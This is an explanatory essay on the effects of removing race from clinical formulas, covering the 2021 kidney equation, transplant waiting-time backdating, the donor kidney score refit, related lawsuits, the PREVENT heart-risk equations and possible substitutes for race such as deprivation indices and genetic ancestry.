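Stanford Health Care in California switched equations on December 1, 2021. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, studied 547,194 adults who had a kidney blood test there between January 2019 and September 2023. Compared with the 2009 equation, the new one lowered Black patients' eGFR by 10% on average and put 18% of their measurements in a more severe stage of kidney disease. It raised everyone else's eGFR by 5% on average and put 12% of their measurements in a milder stage.

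The researchers then asked whether doctors sent more patients to kidney specialists. They used an interrupted time series, the method Hikade and colleagues applied to births, to compare referral rates after the switch with the rates expected under the old equation. The table gives both, per 10,000 patients per quarter.

| Group and outcome | With the new equation | Expected with the old one |
|---|---|---|
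| Black patients, referrals | 34 | 38 |
| Black patients, specialist visits | 188 | 189 |
| Other patients, referrals | 20 | 21 |
| Other patients, specialist visits | 102 | 100 |

None of these differences was distinguishable from chance. One reason may be that 58% of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, where doctors would seldom refer anyone on eGFR alone. Doctors also look at protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure. The median wait between referral and appointment also rose from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023, so the specialist clinics could hardly have seen many more patients even if doctors had referred them.

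The result for Black patients is less certain than the study's size suggests. They made up under 5% of the sample, and only 687 of them had a referral in almost five years, or about 36 a quarter. The new equation multiplied their referral rate by an estimated 0.84, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.57 to 1.23. The study could therefore have missed a rise of a fifth, which would matter to patients. The estimate for visits is more precise, at 0.99 with a range from 0.83 to 1.17.

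Cusick and colleagues also doubt that referrals were the main problem. Stanford's doctors were already referring Black patients 1.7 times as often as others, and earlier research had found that Black patients got more specialist kidney care than white patients. But Black Americans are at least three times as likely as white Americans to progress to kidney failure, so a referral rate 1.7 times as high may still fall short of the need.

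### Who gained a diagnosis and who lost one

Larger health systems have recalculated old blood tests to see whose diagnosis would change. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, did this for 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System, which covers service members, retirees and their families. They counted people whose eGFR stayed below 60 for at least 90 days, the usual standard for moderate or severe kidney disease. With the new equation, the number of Black adults with the disease rose 58.1%, from 4,147 to 6,556, while the number of other adults with it fell 30.4%, from 27,596 to 19,213.

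Changing the equation reversed which group appeared to have more kidney disease. The old equation classified 1.47% of Black adults and 2.26% of other adults as having the disease, while the new one classified 2.32% and 1.58%. The new order looks more plausible because the two groups were of similar age and Black Americans have far more kidney failure, though this doesn't show that each new diagnosis is correct.

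Other recalculations raised the number of Black adults classified as having kidney disease by 23.4% at the University of Washington and by 10.9% in a national survey. Both relied on a single blood test, and the survey figure also included people with a normal eGFR and protein in their urine, whose diagnosis does not depend on the equation. Using the new equation in the Veterans Affairs system would add a diagnosis for 66,190 Black veterans and remove it for 289,242 other veterans.

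The people who lose a diagnosis have received much less attention. In the military data there were 8,383 of them, more than three for every Black adult who gained one. Their median age was 71, compared with 60 for the Black adults. Since the new equation tends to overestimate non-Black people's kidney function, some of them probably have the disease. A 71-year-old whose old estimate was just below the diagnostic threshold may come to little harm from losing the diagnosis. A higher estimate is more serious for people with failing kidneys. The number of non-Black adults with an eGFR below 20, the level for joining the transplant list, fell from 719 to 515, while the number of Black adults rose from 144 to 191.

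A new diagnosis can also have drawbacks. Among active-duty personnel, the number of Black adults with kidney disease rose from 216 to 523 under the new equation, and kidney disease can affect whether someone is fit to deploy. An eGFR between 45 and 59 also rules out donating a kidney, and the new equation put 1,914 more Black adults in that range. Because many living donors give to a relative, this could leave Black patients with fewer potential donors.

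### Drug doses

Doctors reduce or stop many drugs when kidney function falls below certain levels. The military study counted how many people would cross those levels.

| eGFR | Decisions that can change | Black adults, old → new | Other adults, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–44 | Dose of some blood pressure drugs | 1,065 → 1,468 | 8,444 → 6,075 |
| 20–29 | Metformin for diabetes | 364 → 409 | 2,017 → 1,514 |
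| Below 20 | SGLT2 inhibitors, which slow kidney disease | 144 → 191 | 719 → 515 |

For some drugs, a lower eGFR can mean less treatment. The last two rows together show that 92 more Black adults would have an eGFR below 30, where doctors generally stop metformin. Forty-seven more would be below 20, where doctors generally do not start an SGLT2 inhibitor, even though people with kidney disease have much to gain from one. If the new equation underestimates their kidney function, as it did on average for Black participants in the group's own tests, some would lose a useful drug unnecessarily. Other patients risk getting too high a dose. Oliver and colleagues counted the people on either side of each cutoff but did not examine what their doctors prescribed.

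The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because pharmacists have long dosed many drugs with the 1976 equation, which never had a race term. In January 2025 the National Kidney Foundation published a consensus document that asks clinicians to use race-free eGFR for drug decisions too, according to Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025). The document argues that race-free eGFR "more accurately predicts drug clearance" and would give doctors and pharmacists one measure of kidney function for every purpose, HMP Global Learning Network reports.

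The document also recommends accounting for body size, which can change the estimate more than the race multiplier did. Laboratories report eGFR for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, but at the same eGFR, a larger person's kidneys clear more of a drug in total. For a patient with a surface of 2.2 square metres and an eGFR of 28, the rate for their actual size is 28 × 2.2/1.73, or about 35.6 ml per minute. This adjustment raises the figure by 27%, compared with 16% for the old race multiplier, and moves the patient from below 30 to above it.

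### Joining the transplant list

The July 2022 rule lets transplant programmes use any eGFR formula without a race variable, so a borderline candidate can still qualify at one hospital but not at another that uses a different formula. Written for the transplant network's committees, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it.

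The number of Black candidates joining the kidney list rose 15%, from 24,809 to 28,427, while new entries to the list as a whole rose 12%. The share of Black candidates who joined before they needed dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Among Black recipients, the share who got a kidney without ever going on dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%. One would expect these changes if the multiplier had been keeping people with failing kidneys off the list until they were on dialysis.

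Li gives no comparable figures for other races, so a general trend towards earlier listing could account for some of the change. The second period also includes 18 months of backdating, so any later gain in transplants is hard to credit to the listing rule alone. A new candidate's chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates and only from 20.6% to 21.8% for white candidates, but it also rose from 18.0% to 21.3% for Asian candidates, whom neither rule was meant to help.

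Deaths on the waiting list fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates. They fell in every other group as well, and the earlier period included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, so Li does not attribute the fall to the rule.

### How backdating works

Waiting time largely determines who is offered a donated kidney. The transplant network's board voted unanimously in December 2022 to correct waiting times for Black candidates, and the policy took effect on January 5, 2023, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, published by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit organisation that has run the transplant system under a federal contract.

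Every transplant programme had a year to review its list. For each Black candidate, staff looked for an old blood test with an eGFR above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. If the network accepts the document, the candidate's waiting time starts on the date of that test.

Suppose a laboratory report from March 2018 gave a Black woman two estimates of her kidney function, 22 if she was African American and 19 if she was not. She began dialysis and joined the transplant waiting list in September 2020. Her waiting time used to start that month, but it now starts in March 2018, two and a half years earlier.

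In one way this policy does more than undo the multiplier. A white woman whose eGFR reached 19 in March 2018 got waiting time from that month only if a hospital had already registered her. Otherwise, her waiting time began when she registered or started dialysis. The policy in effect assumes that a Black candidate would have registered as soon as a race-blind result allowed it. That assumption is generous, but nobody can know when her doctor would have referred her, and the multiplier may be why he did not refer her sooner.

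But the policy gives nothing to some patients whom the multiplier may have delayed by months. For example, a patient whose race-adjusted eGFR was 26 at one test and 17 at the next has no qualifying result, because neither test fell in the gap between the two formulas. The policy also cannot help Black patients who died before they reached the list.

Programmes started slowly. By July 2023 OPTN had processed 6,103 modifications, but only 12 of 232 programmes had certified that their review was complete.

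### More transplants for Black candidates

The main national evaluation, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026 and covered January 2022 to June 2025. It included 181,314 active candidates, 56,344 of them Black, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Programmes had obtained waiting-time credit for 21,119 people. The median credit was 1.7 years, half of the credits were between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the longest was 21.2 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to Word In Black (2026), so the median credit is worth a third to a half of it.

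Some patients benefited quickly. In 2023, Craig Merritt learned that he would get four years of credit, and he had a new kidney within days, according to his account in the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

Using an interrupted time series, the researchers found that transplants to Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (range 3.5 to 7.0) when the policy began. This is almost certainly a monthly rate, because the study reports the later trend per month and the figures in Li's report show a similar monthly rise. Dividing transplants by time spent waiting gives about 20.6 transplants a month per 1,000 Black candidates in the two years before July 2022 and 25.4 in the two years after, a rise of 4.8. If 5.3 is a monthly rate, the policy brought roughly 60 more transplants a year for every 1,000 Black candidates, on a base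 of about 250. If it were a yearly rate, the gain would be only about 2%.

The same rough calculation gives 27.2 a month for white candidates before the change and 28.6 after. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about half.

Two other analyses support the finding. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, used the national transplant registry to compare the 14 months before and after the policy. After adjusting for age, insurance, education, illness and time on dialysis, they found that the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races, with no apparent difference in deaths. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that candidates with a modification were significantly more likely to get a kidney, according to *A Race-Inclusive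 Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). This is expected, since a modification moves candidates up the queue.

After the initial jump, transplants to Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. At that pace, it would take more than four years to cancel the jump. The rate fell equally fast for other candidates, so the decline doesn't show that the policy is wearing off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, said in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the policy had repaid a historical debt, and that getting onto the list remained the harder problem.

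### Did other candidates lose?

A donated kidney can go to only one person, so moving some candidates up the queue moves others down. Yet the study found no significant change in transplants for other candidates. News reports, including HealthDay (2026), give the estimate as an increase of 0.6 per 1,000 listings, but the range of −1.8 to 0.7 centres on about −0.6, so the estimate is probably missing a minus sign.

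The study had about 2.2 non-Black candidates for every Black candidate. If all the extra kidneys for Black candidates had come from non-Black candidates, the non-Black transplant rate would have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000, which is outside the range. A small loss is still possible. A growing supply of kidneys cushioned it. In Li's figures, total transplants rose from 49,296 to 54,621 between the two periods, with increases in every racial group. Black recipients got 2,495 of the 5,325 additional transplants.

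Other patients did not receive fewer transplants in total, as Garimella emphasised, but some of them would have had a kidney sooner if the supply had grown and the order of the queue had not changed. If Black patients had received the same share of transplants as before, about 980 of the kidneys they got in those two years would have gone to other patients. Supporters of the policy can reply that those patients had never fairly earned their earlier places in the queue, which is a better defence than saying nobody lost out.

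The supply of donor kidneys may not keep reducing the effect. From November 2024 to October 2025, surgeons recovered 28,746 kidneys from deceased adult donors, 4% fewer than the year before, and transplants from these donors fell from 20,854 to 20,699.

### Who missed out

The multiplier was supposed to affect every Black patient in the same way, but the remedy depends on each patient's records. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed up 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. UNOS had identified all of them as candidates for a modification, but only 109 received one. Of the rest, 104 had no qualifying laboratory result that staff could find, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died.

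The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. One passage of the paper swaps the mean and median, and the discussion then reports that the median exceeded an earlier forecast of 1.9 years, when it was slightly lower. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney transplant.

The 104 missing results can't all be counted as lost credit, because UNOS had listed the centre's Black candidates without knowing whether they had a qualifying test. Some may never have had a result in the gap between the formulas, and others first learned of their disease when their kidneys failed. But a transplant centre often cannot see the results of blood tests done in emergency departments, doctors' surgeries and commercial laboratories. Obayemi and colleagues propose having staff help patients request those records.

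Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally received a modification, and that the share varied between centres. Other single hospitals have reported 26% and 54.3%. Some centres may have had more patients who qualified, and some may have searched harder for them. Schold also suggested that people with better access to care had more old tests to find. If so, the remedy shares a weakness that critics see in race-blind models, because it relies on records produced by unequal care. The Northwestern data support this only faintly. Of the patients without credit, 41% lived in the second most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 28% of those with it. But the overall difference across the five levels of deprivation could easily be due to chance, and the two groups had similar insurance and education.

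The network has since tightened the rules, after a compliance committee saw a need for clearer directions (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Programmes must now write down which sources they search, such as dialysis centres and outside laboratories, and tell each candidate whether they found anything. These requirements took effect on September 10, 2025 (OPTN, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Programmes must also confirm each candidate's race at registration, because only candidates listed as Black can get the credit. Correcting a race-adjusted formula has therefore required the transplant system to continue recording race, with more care than before.

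### Donor race and the quality score

The transplant system also removed race from the Kidney Donor Risk Index, which it uses to rate donor kidneys. The race term had raised the estimated risk of failure by about 20%. The index is converted to a percentile called the Kidney Donor Profile Index, on which a score of 69 means that a kidney is more likely to fail than 69% of the kidneys recovered in a recent year. The score affects who is offered a kidney, since the lowest-scoring kidneys go first to the patients likely to live longest, and whether anyone accepts it. In 2024, about 70% of kidneys that scored above 85 went unused, compared with 3.5% of those that scored 20 or below.

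On October 31, 2024, the network dropped donor race and hepatitis C infection from the formula and refitted it on transplants from 2018 to 2021. Booker (2025), in *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*, found that over the next six months Black donors' median score fell from 69 to 58, while White donors' rose from 57 to 64 and Hispanic donors' from 46 to 54. Because the score is a ranking, some donors' scores must rise when others' fall.

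*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after it. The table shows the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted.

| Score | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 (best) | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
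| 21–34 | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85 | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100 | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Use of Black donors' kidneys rose overall but fell within every score band. He and colleagues suggest that some centres may still be rating these kidneys lower out of habit. But the drop within bands would appear even if surgeons judged every kidney as they had before. A kidney that used to score 30 and now scores 18 leaves a band where it was among the better ones and joins the best band, where it is probably less attractive than the kidneys already there, so average use falls in both bands. Kidneys from other donors moved into worse bands, and their averages rose.

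The bottom row is a better guide, because no kidney can move out of it. It shows a rise of 4.6 percentage points for Black donors and 2.0 for others. If the new formula caused the difference, it saved about 100 kidneys from Black donors that year. But the margins of error overlap, and in August 2025 the federal government also acted against hospitals' practice of offering kidneys out of the official order. The number of kidneys transplanted from Black donors still fell, from 2,838 to 2,765, because surgeons recovered fewer.

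Under the old formula, surgeons used Black donors' kidneys more often than other donors' kidneys in all four score bands, perhaps because they thought the race penalty was too harsh. Under the new formula, they use Black donors' kidneys less often in three of the four bands. The right penalty may have been smaller than the old one but not zero, or surgeons may still be influenced by the donor's race. How long these kidneys last will help distinguish between these explanations, but that will take years to learn.

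### The lawsuits

Anthony Randall, a Black barber in Los Angeles, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai hospital after waiting more than five years for a kidney. He was on dialysis three times a week and could no longer work. He asked for millions of dollars in damages, a better place on the waiting list and permission to represent other Black patients in a class action, according to Medical Brief's *US man sues over alleged racial bias in transplant algorithm*. He claimed that UNOS allowed and encouraged the use of race-adjusted scores for years after evidence against them emerged in 2011, and was then slow to correct the damage, according to a case summary by midpage (2024).

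In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether to let the case proceed as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). The same month a judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a similar suit that a Black veteran brought under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). At least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023, according to Word In Black.

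In the 2021 tests, deleting the multiplier gave Black patients a larger average error than keeping it, so UNOS could argue that a race-blind result was no more accurate. The plaintiffs can answer that two patients with the same blood test result got different access to a transplant because of their race, so the accuracy of the old equation does not settle these cases.

Proving how much each person lost will be harder, because it requires old laboratory results that many patients no longer have. But damages could help people whom backdating cannot, such as those who spent extra years on dialysis and had their transplant before 2023.

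## What could take the place of race in a clinical formula?

The lawsuits concern a formula that laboratories no longer use. Anyone writing a new formula has to decide what, if anything, should replace race. The candidates range from a protein in the patient's blood to the poverty rate of the patient's neighbourhood, and their usefulness depends on why race helped the old formula.

The most satisfying replacement for race is a better biological marker, where one exists. Cystatin C, for example, closed most of the racial gap in the kidney equation. For most diseases, nobody has found a single marker that works as well, so developers combine several partial ones. The largest attempt is PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), a set of heart-risk equations that the American Heart Association released in 2023.

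### What PREVENT removed and what it added

From 2013, US doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The developers had data on 24,626 people, 4,288 of them African American, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*. They wrote separate equations for Black and White men and women. For everyone else, doctors used the equations for White people, which overestimated risk for Asian and Hispanic people.

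PREVENT has separate equations for men and women but not for racial groups. Its developers argued that race should not influence a patient's diagnosis and treatment (Northwestern University, *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race*, 2023). They fitted the equations to data on 3.28 million adults (American College of Cardiology, *Development and Validation of AHA's PREVENT Equations*, 2024). Of these, 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian (*Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*). The 13% comes to about 430,000 Black adults, 100 times as many as in the old data.

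The basic version uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes, use of statins or blood pressure drugs, and kidney function (eGFR), which the old equations left out. Doctors can add up to three more inputs: HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months; urine albumin, a protein that leaks through damaged kidneys; and a social deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code.

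In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each input changes the predicted risk. The table gives the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, for a 50-year-old whose other values are average.

| Input | Range | Woman's risk | Man's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR | 120 down to 15 | 1.7% to 13.8% | 3.0% to 17.1% |
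| Systolic blood pressure | 90 to 200 | 1.4% to 8.2% | 2.3% to 11.9% |
| HbA1c, in people with diabetes | 6.5% to 15% | 3.6% to 10.2% | 5.0% to 12.5% |
| Albumin in urine | 0 to 1,000 mg/g | 0.9% to 4.0% | 1.3% to 6.2% |
| Neighbourhood deprivation | least to most deprived tenth | 1.6% to 2.0% | 2.5% to 3.3% |

The biological inputs can correct large errors for the patients they concern. Among people with high levels of albumin in their urine, actual risk rose faster than the basic equations predicted, with a slope of 1.39 where a perfect match would be 1. Adding the urine albumin test to the equations brought the slope to 1.05 (Khan, Matsushita and Sang, 2024, *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*).

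A measured input also introduces errors. Researchers who apply PREVENT to national data calculate eGFR with the 2021 kidney equation, which underestimated Black participants' kidney function by an average of 3.6 mL/min/1.73 m². When a 50-year-old woman's eGFR falls from 75 to 45, her predicted heart risk rises from 2.2% to 3.9%. At that rate, an error of 3.6 would raise a Black woman's estimated risk by roughly a tenth. PREVENT has no race term, but part of the racial gap in creatinine still affects its estimates through eGFR.

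### What a neighbourhood score can do

The deprivation index seems the natural replacement for the race term because it reflects living conditions, which the developers think explain racial differences in heart disease. It combines census measures such as poverty, education and housing. Moving from the least to the most deprived tenth raises the woman's predicted risk by a quarter and the man's by about a third.

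That effect matters more than it seems to beside the other rows of the table, because about one person in ten lives in the most deprived tenth of areas, while almost nobody has a systolic pressure of 200. It is still too small to stand in for race. If the average Black patient lived three steps higher on the ten-step scale than the average white patient, the index would raise the average Black patient's predicted risk by less than a tenth. One likely reason is that poverty damages the heart partly through smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease, which the equation already includes.

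The index also describes the area where a patient lives, so a surgeon and a hospital cleaner who share a ZIP code get the same score. A man who moves from a poor area to a rich one immediately gets a lower risk estimate, though his arteries have not changed. There is also less evidence for this input, because the developers had ZIP code data for only some participants, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*.

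### Is PREVENT accurate in each group?

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. The equations performed well even though actual rates of cardiovascular disease differed significantly by race and ethnicity. They predicted heart attack and stroke better than the old equations did in each racial and ethnic group. If race-blind predictions can follow rates that differ by race, the inputs must reflect much of the difference.

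The broad categories may hide some errors. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, a study of 542,848 adults, found good overall calibration for these groups but uneven results when the researchers separated Asian patients by ethnic group. The researchers call for risk models tailored to such differences, which would bring ethnicity back into the formula in finer categories than the ones PREVENT removed.

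### Who qualifies for treatment

The projection that about 17 million Americans would lose eligibility for statins or blood pressure drugs assumed that doctors would apply the old treatment thresholds to PREVENT's lower risk estimates. For statins alone, estimates range from 14 to 15 million people. *A Critical Appraisal of Lipid Management in the Post-Statin Era* cites modelling in which this loss of eligibility could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

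In March 2026 the main US heart societies adopted PREVENT for cholesterol treatment and also lowered the risk level at which they firmly recommend a statin from 7.5% to about 5%. They added routes to treatment for people with kidney disease, HIV or a high 30-year risk. In *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) applied both sets of rules to a national survey of adults aged 30 to 79. The share who qualify for a statin rose from 39.8% to 54.3%, an increase of 11.2 million people.

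The same figures allow a rough comparison by race. Eligibility rose from about 47% to 58% among Black adults and from about 39% to 55% among white adults, so the gap narrowed from about 8 points to 3. The survey had only 2,747 participants, so these subgroup figures are uncertain. Eligibility does not guarantee treatment, and 1.7 million of the additional people who qualify have no health insurance.

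Eligibility for blood pressure drugs barely changed when the 2025 guideline replaced a 10% threshold on the old equations with a 7.5% threshold on PREVENT. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Thresholds*, found that it rose from 36.4% to 36.6%, with a stable pattern across racial groups. Few cases depend on the equation, because anyone with a reading of 140/90 or more qualifies regardless, as does anyone with a slightly lower reading who has diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease.

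In both guidelines, the choice of threshold affected who would be offered a drug at least as much as the removal of race did. Both studies simulated what doctors should do under the guidelines, rather than observing what they prescribed.

### Income, insurance and food in the diabetes model

Coots and colleagues tested whether social facts can replace race. They added ten facts about each person to their race-blind diabetes model, which was built from age and BMI: gender, height, weight, greatest past weight, waist measurement, diabetes in the close family, depression, income, health insurance and whether the person felt sure of having enough food.

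The basic model's errors by race persisted. Coots and colleagues do not say how much the errors shrank, but conclude that correcting them without using race and ethnicity seems hard.

Part of the explanation is that the largest errors affected Asian Americans, whose household incomes are on average higher than those of White Americans. An income term could hardly have raised their predictions and may have lowered them. PREVENT, by contrast, uses blood pressure and kidney function, which lie close to heart disease in the chain of causes. They reflect the effects of a hard life, a family trait or a bad diet without anyone having to know which it was. The closest equivalent for diabetes is blood sugar, which the diabetes model cannot use because a high reading is the diagnosis it is meant to predict.

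Crude social measures also leave part of the difference between groups unexplained, for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on whether someone grew up poor, and is 10% for those who did and 5% for those who did not. If 600 of 1,000 people in group A grew up poor, and 200 of 1,000 in group B, the average risk is 8% in A and 6% in B. A survey records only current income, which matches childhood circumstances for 80% of people in each group.

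In group A, 560 people now have low incomes, and 480 of them grew up poor, so the average risk among the 560 is 9.3%. In group B, 320 people have low incomes, and 160 of them grew up poor, so the average risk is 7.5%, which is 1.8 points lower. Among everyone else, the risk is 6.4% in group A and 5.3% in group B, a gap of about 1.1 points. Comparing people with the same current income therefore narrows the original 2-point gap but does not close it. A regression on current income and group would give group membership a sizeable coefficient, even though the groups in this example differ in risk only because more people in group A grew up poor.

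A racial difference that remains after adjustment for income and insurance is not evidence of a genetic cause. It reflects whatever the researchers failed to measure or measured badly. For the same reason, the estimate that social factors explain 26.3% of the Black–white gap in lung function gives little information about the other three-quarters. Nor can a genetic cause be ruled out because a model works without race. If an inherited trait raised blood pressure in one group, a model that includes blood pressure would need no race term, even though the trait was still there.

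Collecting better social data from each patient would leave less unexplained, and a clinic can act on an answer such as "I ran out of food last week" in a way it cannot act on a race code. But patients may not want to answer, and those who see doctors least often have gaps in their records. The data can also do harm if a formula uses them to decide who gets a benefit. A birth calculator that replaced race with insurance might have predicted as well as the old one, but it would have rated poorer women as bad candidates for vaginal birth.

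### Measured exposures

Horsfall and colleagues describe race as an imprecise stand-in for, among other things, a lifetime of environmental exposure. A formula could instead include the exposures themselves, such as smoke, dust at work or polluted air. These vary within a racial group, and some are preventable. PREVENT already includes smoking.

Whether this helps depends on the kind of formula. In a prediction model, years of breathing dust should raise a worker's predicted risk of lung disease. In a reference equation, adjusting for the same exposure would hide the damage. If the software lowered the "normal" lung volume for people who had worked in a cotton mill, a man with mill-damaged lungs would get a normal result. Critics made the same objection to race correction in lung testing, and it would apply to income or postcode too. Doctors should consider exposures when they interpret a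 low result, but the reference equation should not adjust for them.

History is the other obstacle. A test at 50 cannot measure the air someone breathed at five, and few medical records contain it.

### Genetic ancestry

A DNA test can estimate how much of a person's genome resembles that of reference populations from different parts of the world. The result is a set of proportions that does not depend on how staff judge a patient's race by appearance. Two patients who are both recorded as Black can have very different proportions.

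Ancestry correlates with creatinine, but the kidney task force found no study that tested ancestry against measured GFR. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because in a country where people treat one another according to skin colour, ancestry is associated with income, neighbourhood and medical care. In the invented example above, if people with more of a certain ancestry were more likely to grow up poor, ancestry would predict the disease even if no gene were involved. Using it in a formula could then make a social cause look like a laboratory finding, which is what critics say the race terms did.

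Ancestry is also a proxy for particular genes, so when a known gene affects a result, the gene is the better input. A doctor who suspects sickle cell disease, for example, tests for the mutation and learns little more from an ancestry percentage. When no such gene is known, ancestry is more precise than race but mostly leaves the same uncertainty.

### What the public accepts

Manski knew of no research on how many Americans object to using race in risk estimates. There have since been two public surveys on the question.

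*Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 994 adults living in 43 countries. For an imaginary cancer risk calculator, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input, but 47.1% were comfortable with a postal code. About 13% were uncomfortable with race and 33% with a postal code. While 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race, 87.9% were comfortable with its use if a clinician explained why. For lung, kidney and heart calculators, between 40.0% and 47.6% preferred the race-specific version and between 16.7% and 28.2% the race-free one. The pattern held across racial groups and among people who said they had experienced racism in health care.

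The other survey covered 1,750 US adults. Cheng writes in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* that the sample was nationally representative and that there had been no large-scale figures on patients' preferences before the survey. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 79.8% wanted their physician to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out.

These answers count against the assumption that patients would welcome a ZIP code in place of race, but they are weaker evidence that the public wants race back. If the American question resembled that summary, it offered a choice between a doctor who uses everything and one who ignores something, and most people will choose the first no matter what is ignored. The multinational participants were volunteers on a paid survey website with a median age of 32, so many had probably never needed any of these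 calculators. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. This makes the views of small groups easier to see, but the overall percentages don't represent any country's population, and "race" does not mean the same thing in all 43 countries.

People may also be uncomfortable with the use of postal codes for reasons that have little to do with fairness, such as not wanting to share where they live or seeing no connection between an address and a tumour. The respondents also had no result of their own at stake. Torri Mockler, whose predicted chance of a vaginal birth fell from 65.7% to 49.5% with one label, might answer differently from someone imagining a calculator.

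Depending on the calculator, between 22.1% and 42.9% of the multinational respondents did not feel represented by its racial categories. The figure was highest for the heart equations, which had offered only White, Black and "other". Specialists lean the other way from the public. In a survey of 66 US lung doctors, 64% recommended the race-averaged lung equations and 9% the race-specific ones.

### Checking a model before use

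Reviewers who judge prediction models often use a checklist called PROBAST, which asks whether the data and statistics are sound but not whether a model works equally well for each racial group. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned an addition. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, set out ten questions that apply whether or not a model uses race. They ask, among other things:

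- whether the developers recorded race consistently and with adequate categories, and whether the mix of people in the data resembles that of the patients who will get the score
- why the developers included race, if they did
- whether missing data or loss of contact with participants was more common in some groups
- whether the model predicts the real outcome or a stand-in such as cost
- whether each group had enough cases to test the model separately, and how accurate it was in each

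The guidance suggests at least 100 outcomes for that last test. About 61 of the 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients in the colorectal cancer study had a recurrence, which is too few by this standard.

A trial run of the checklist on the Pooled Cohort Equations showed that they did not account for deaths from other causes. Someone who dies in a car crash can no longer have a heart attack, so a model that ignores such deaths overestimates heart risk, especially in groups with higher death rates. The overestimate was therefore probably worse for Black Americans. PREVENT's developers corrected this by changing the method and did not need a substitute for race.

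The trial did not change the equations' overall grade, which was already "high risk of bias". Most published models get that grade from PROBAST alone, so the extra questions can describe a problem better than they can rank models. The expert support is also thin, since only nine of the 21 specialists the team approached responded, and only one of the nine identified as an expert in health equity. The nine disagreed most about whether developers should avoid using race as a proxy for something they could measure better, and the final version has no separate question on this.

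Under the checklist, developers are expected to explain why they used race, but not why they used a ZIP code, an insurance type or a blood pressure diagnosis, any of which can reflect the same inequity. Developers should give the same account of every input that might stand in for race: what it represents, who measured it and how, which patients lack it, and whether clinics will record it the same way. They should also say what the formula is for, because, as Horsfall and colleagues point out, even an accurate score can distribute a scarce treatment unfairly.

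The most useful thing to publish would be a comparison of the model's errors in each group with race, without it, and with the proposed substitute. Coots and colleagues made this comparison for diabetes, but Grobman's group did not for the new birth calculator.

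## What is lost when race also disappears from health records?

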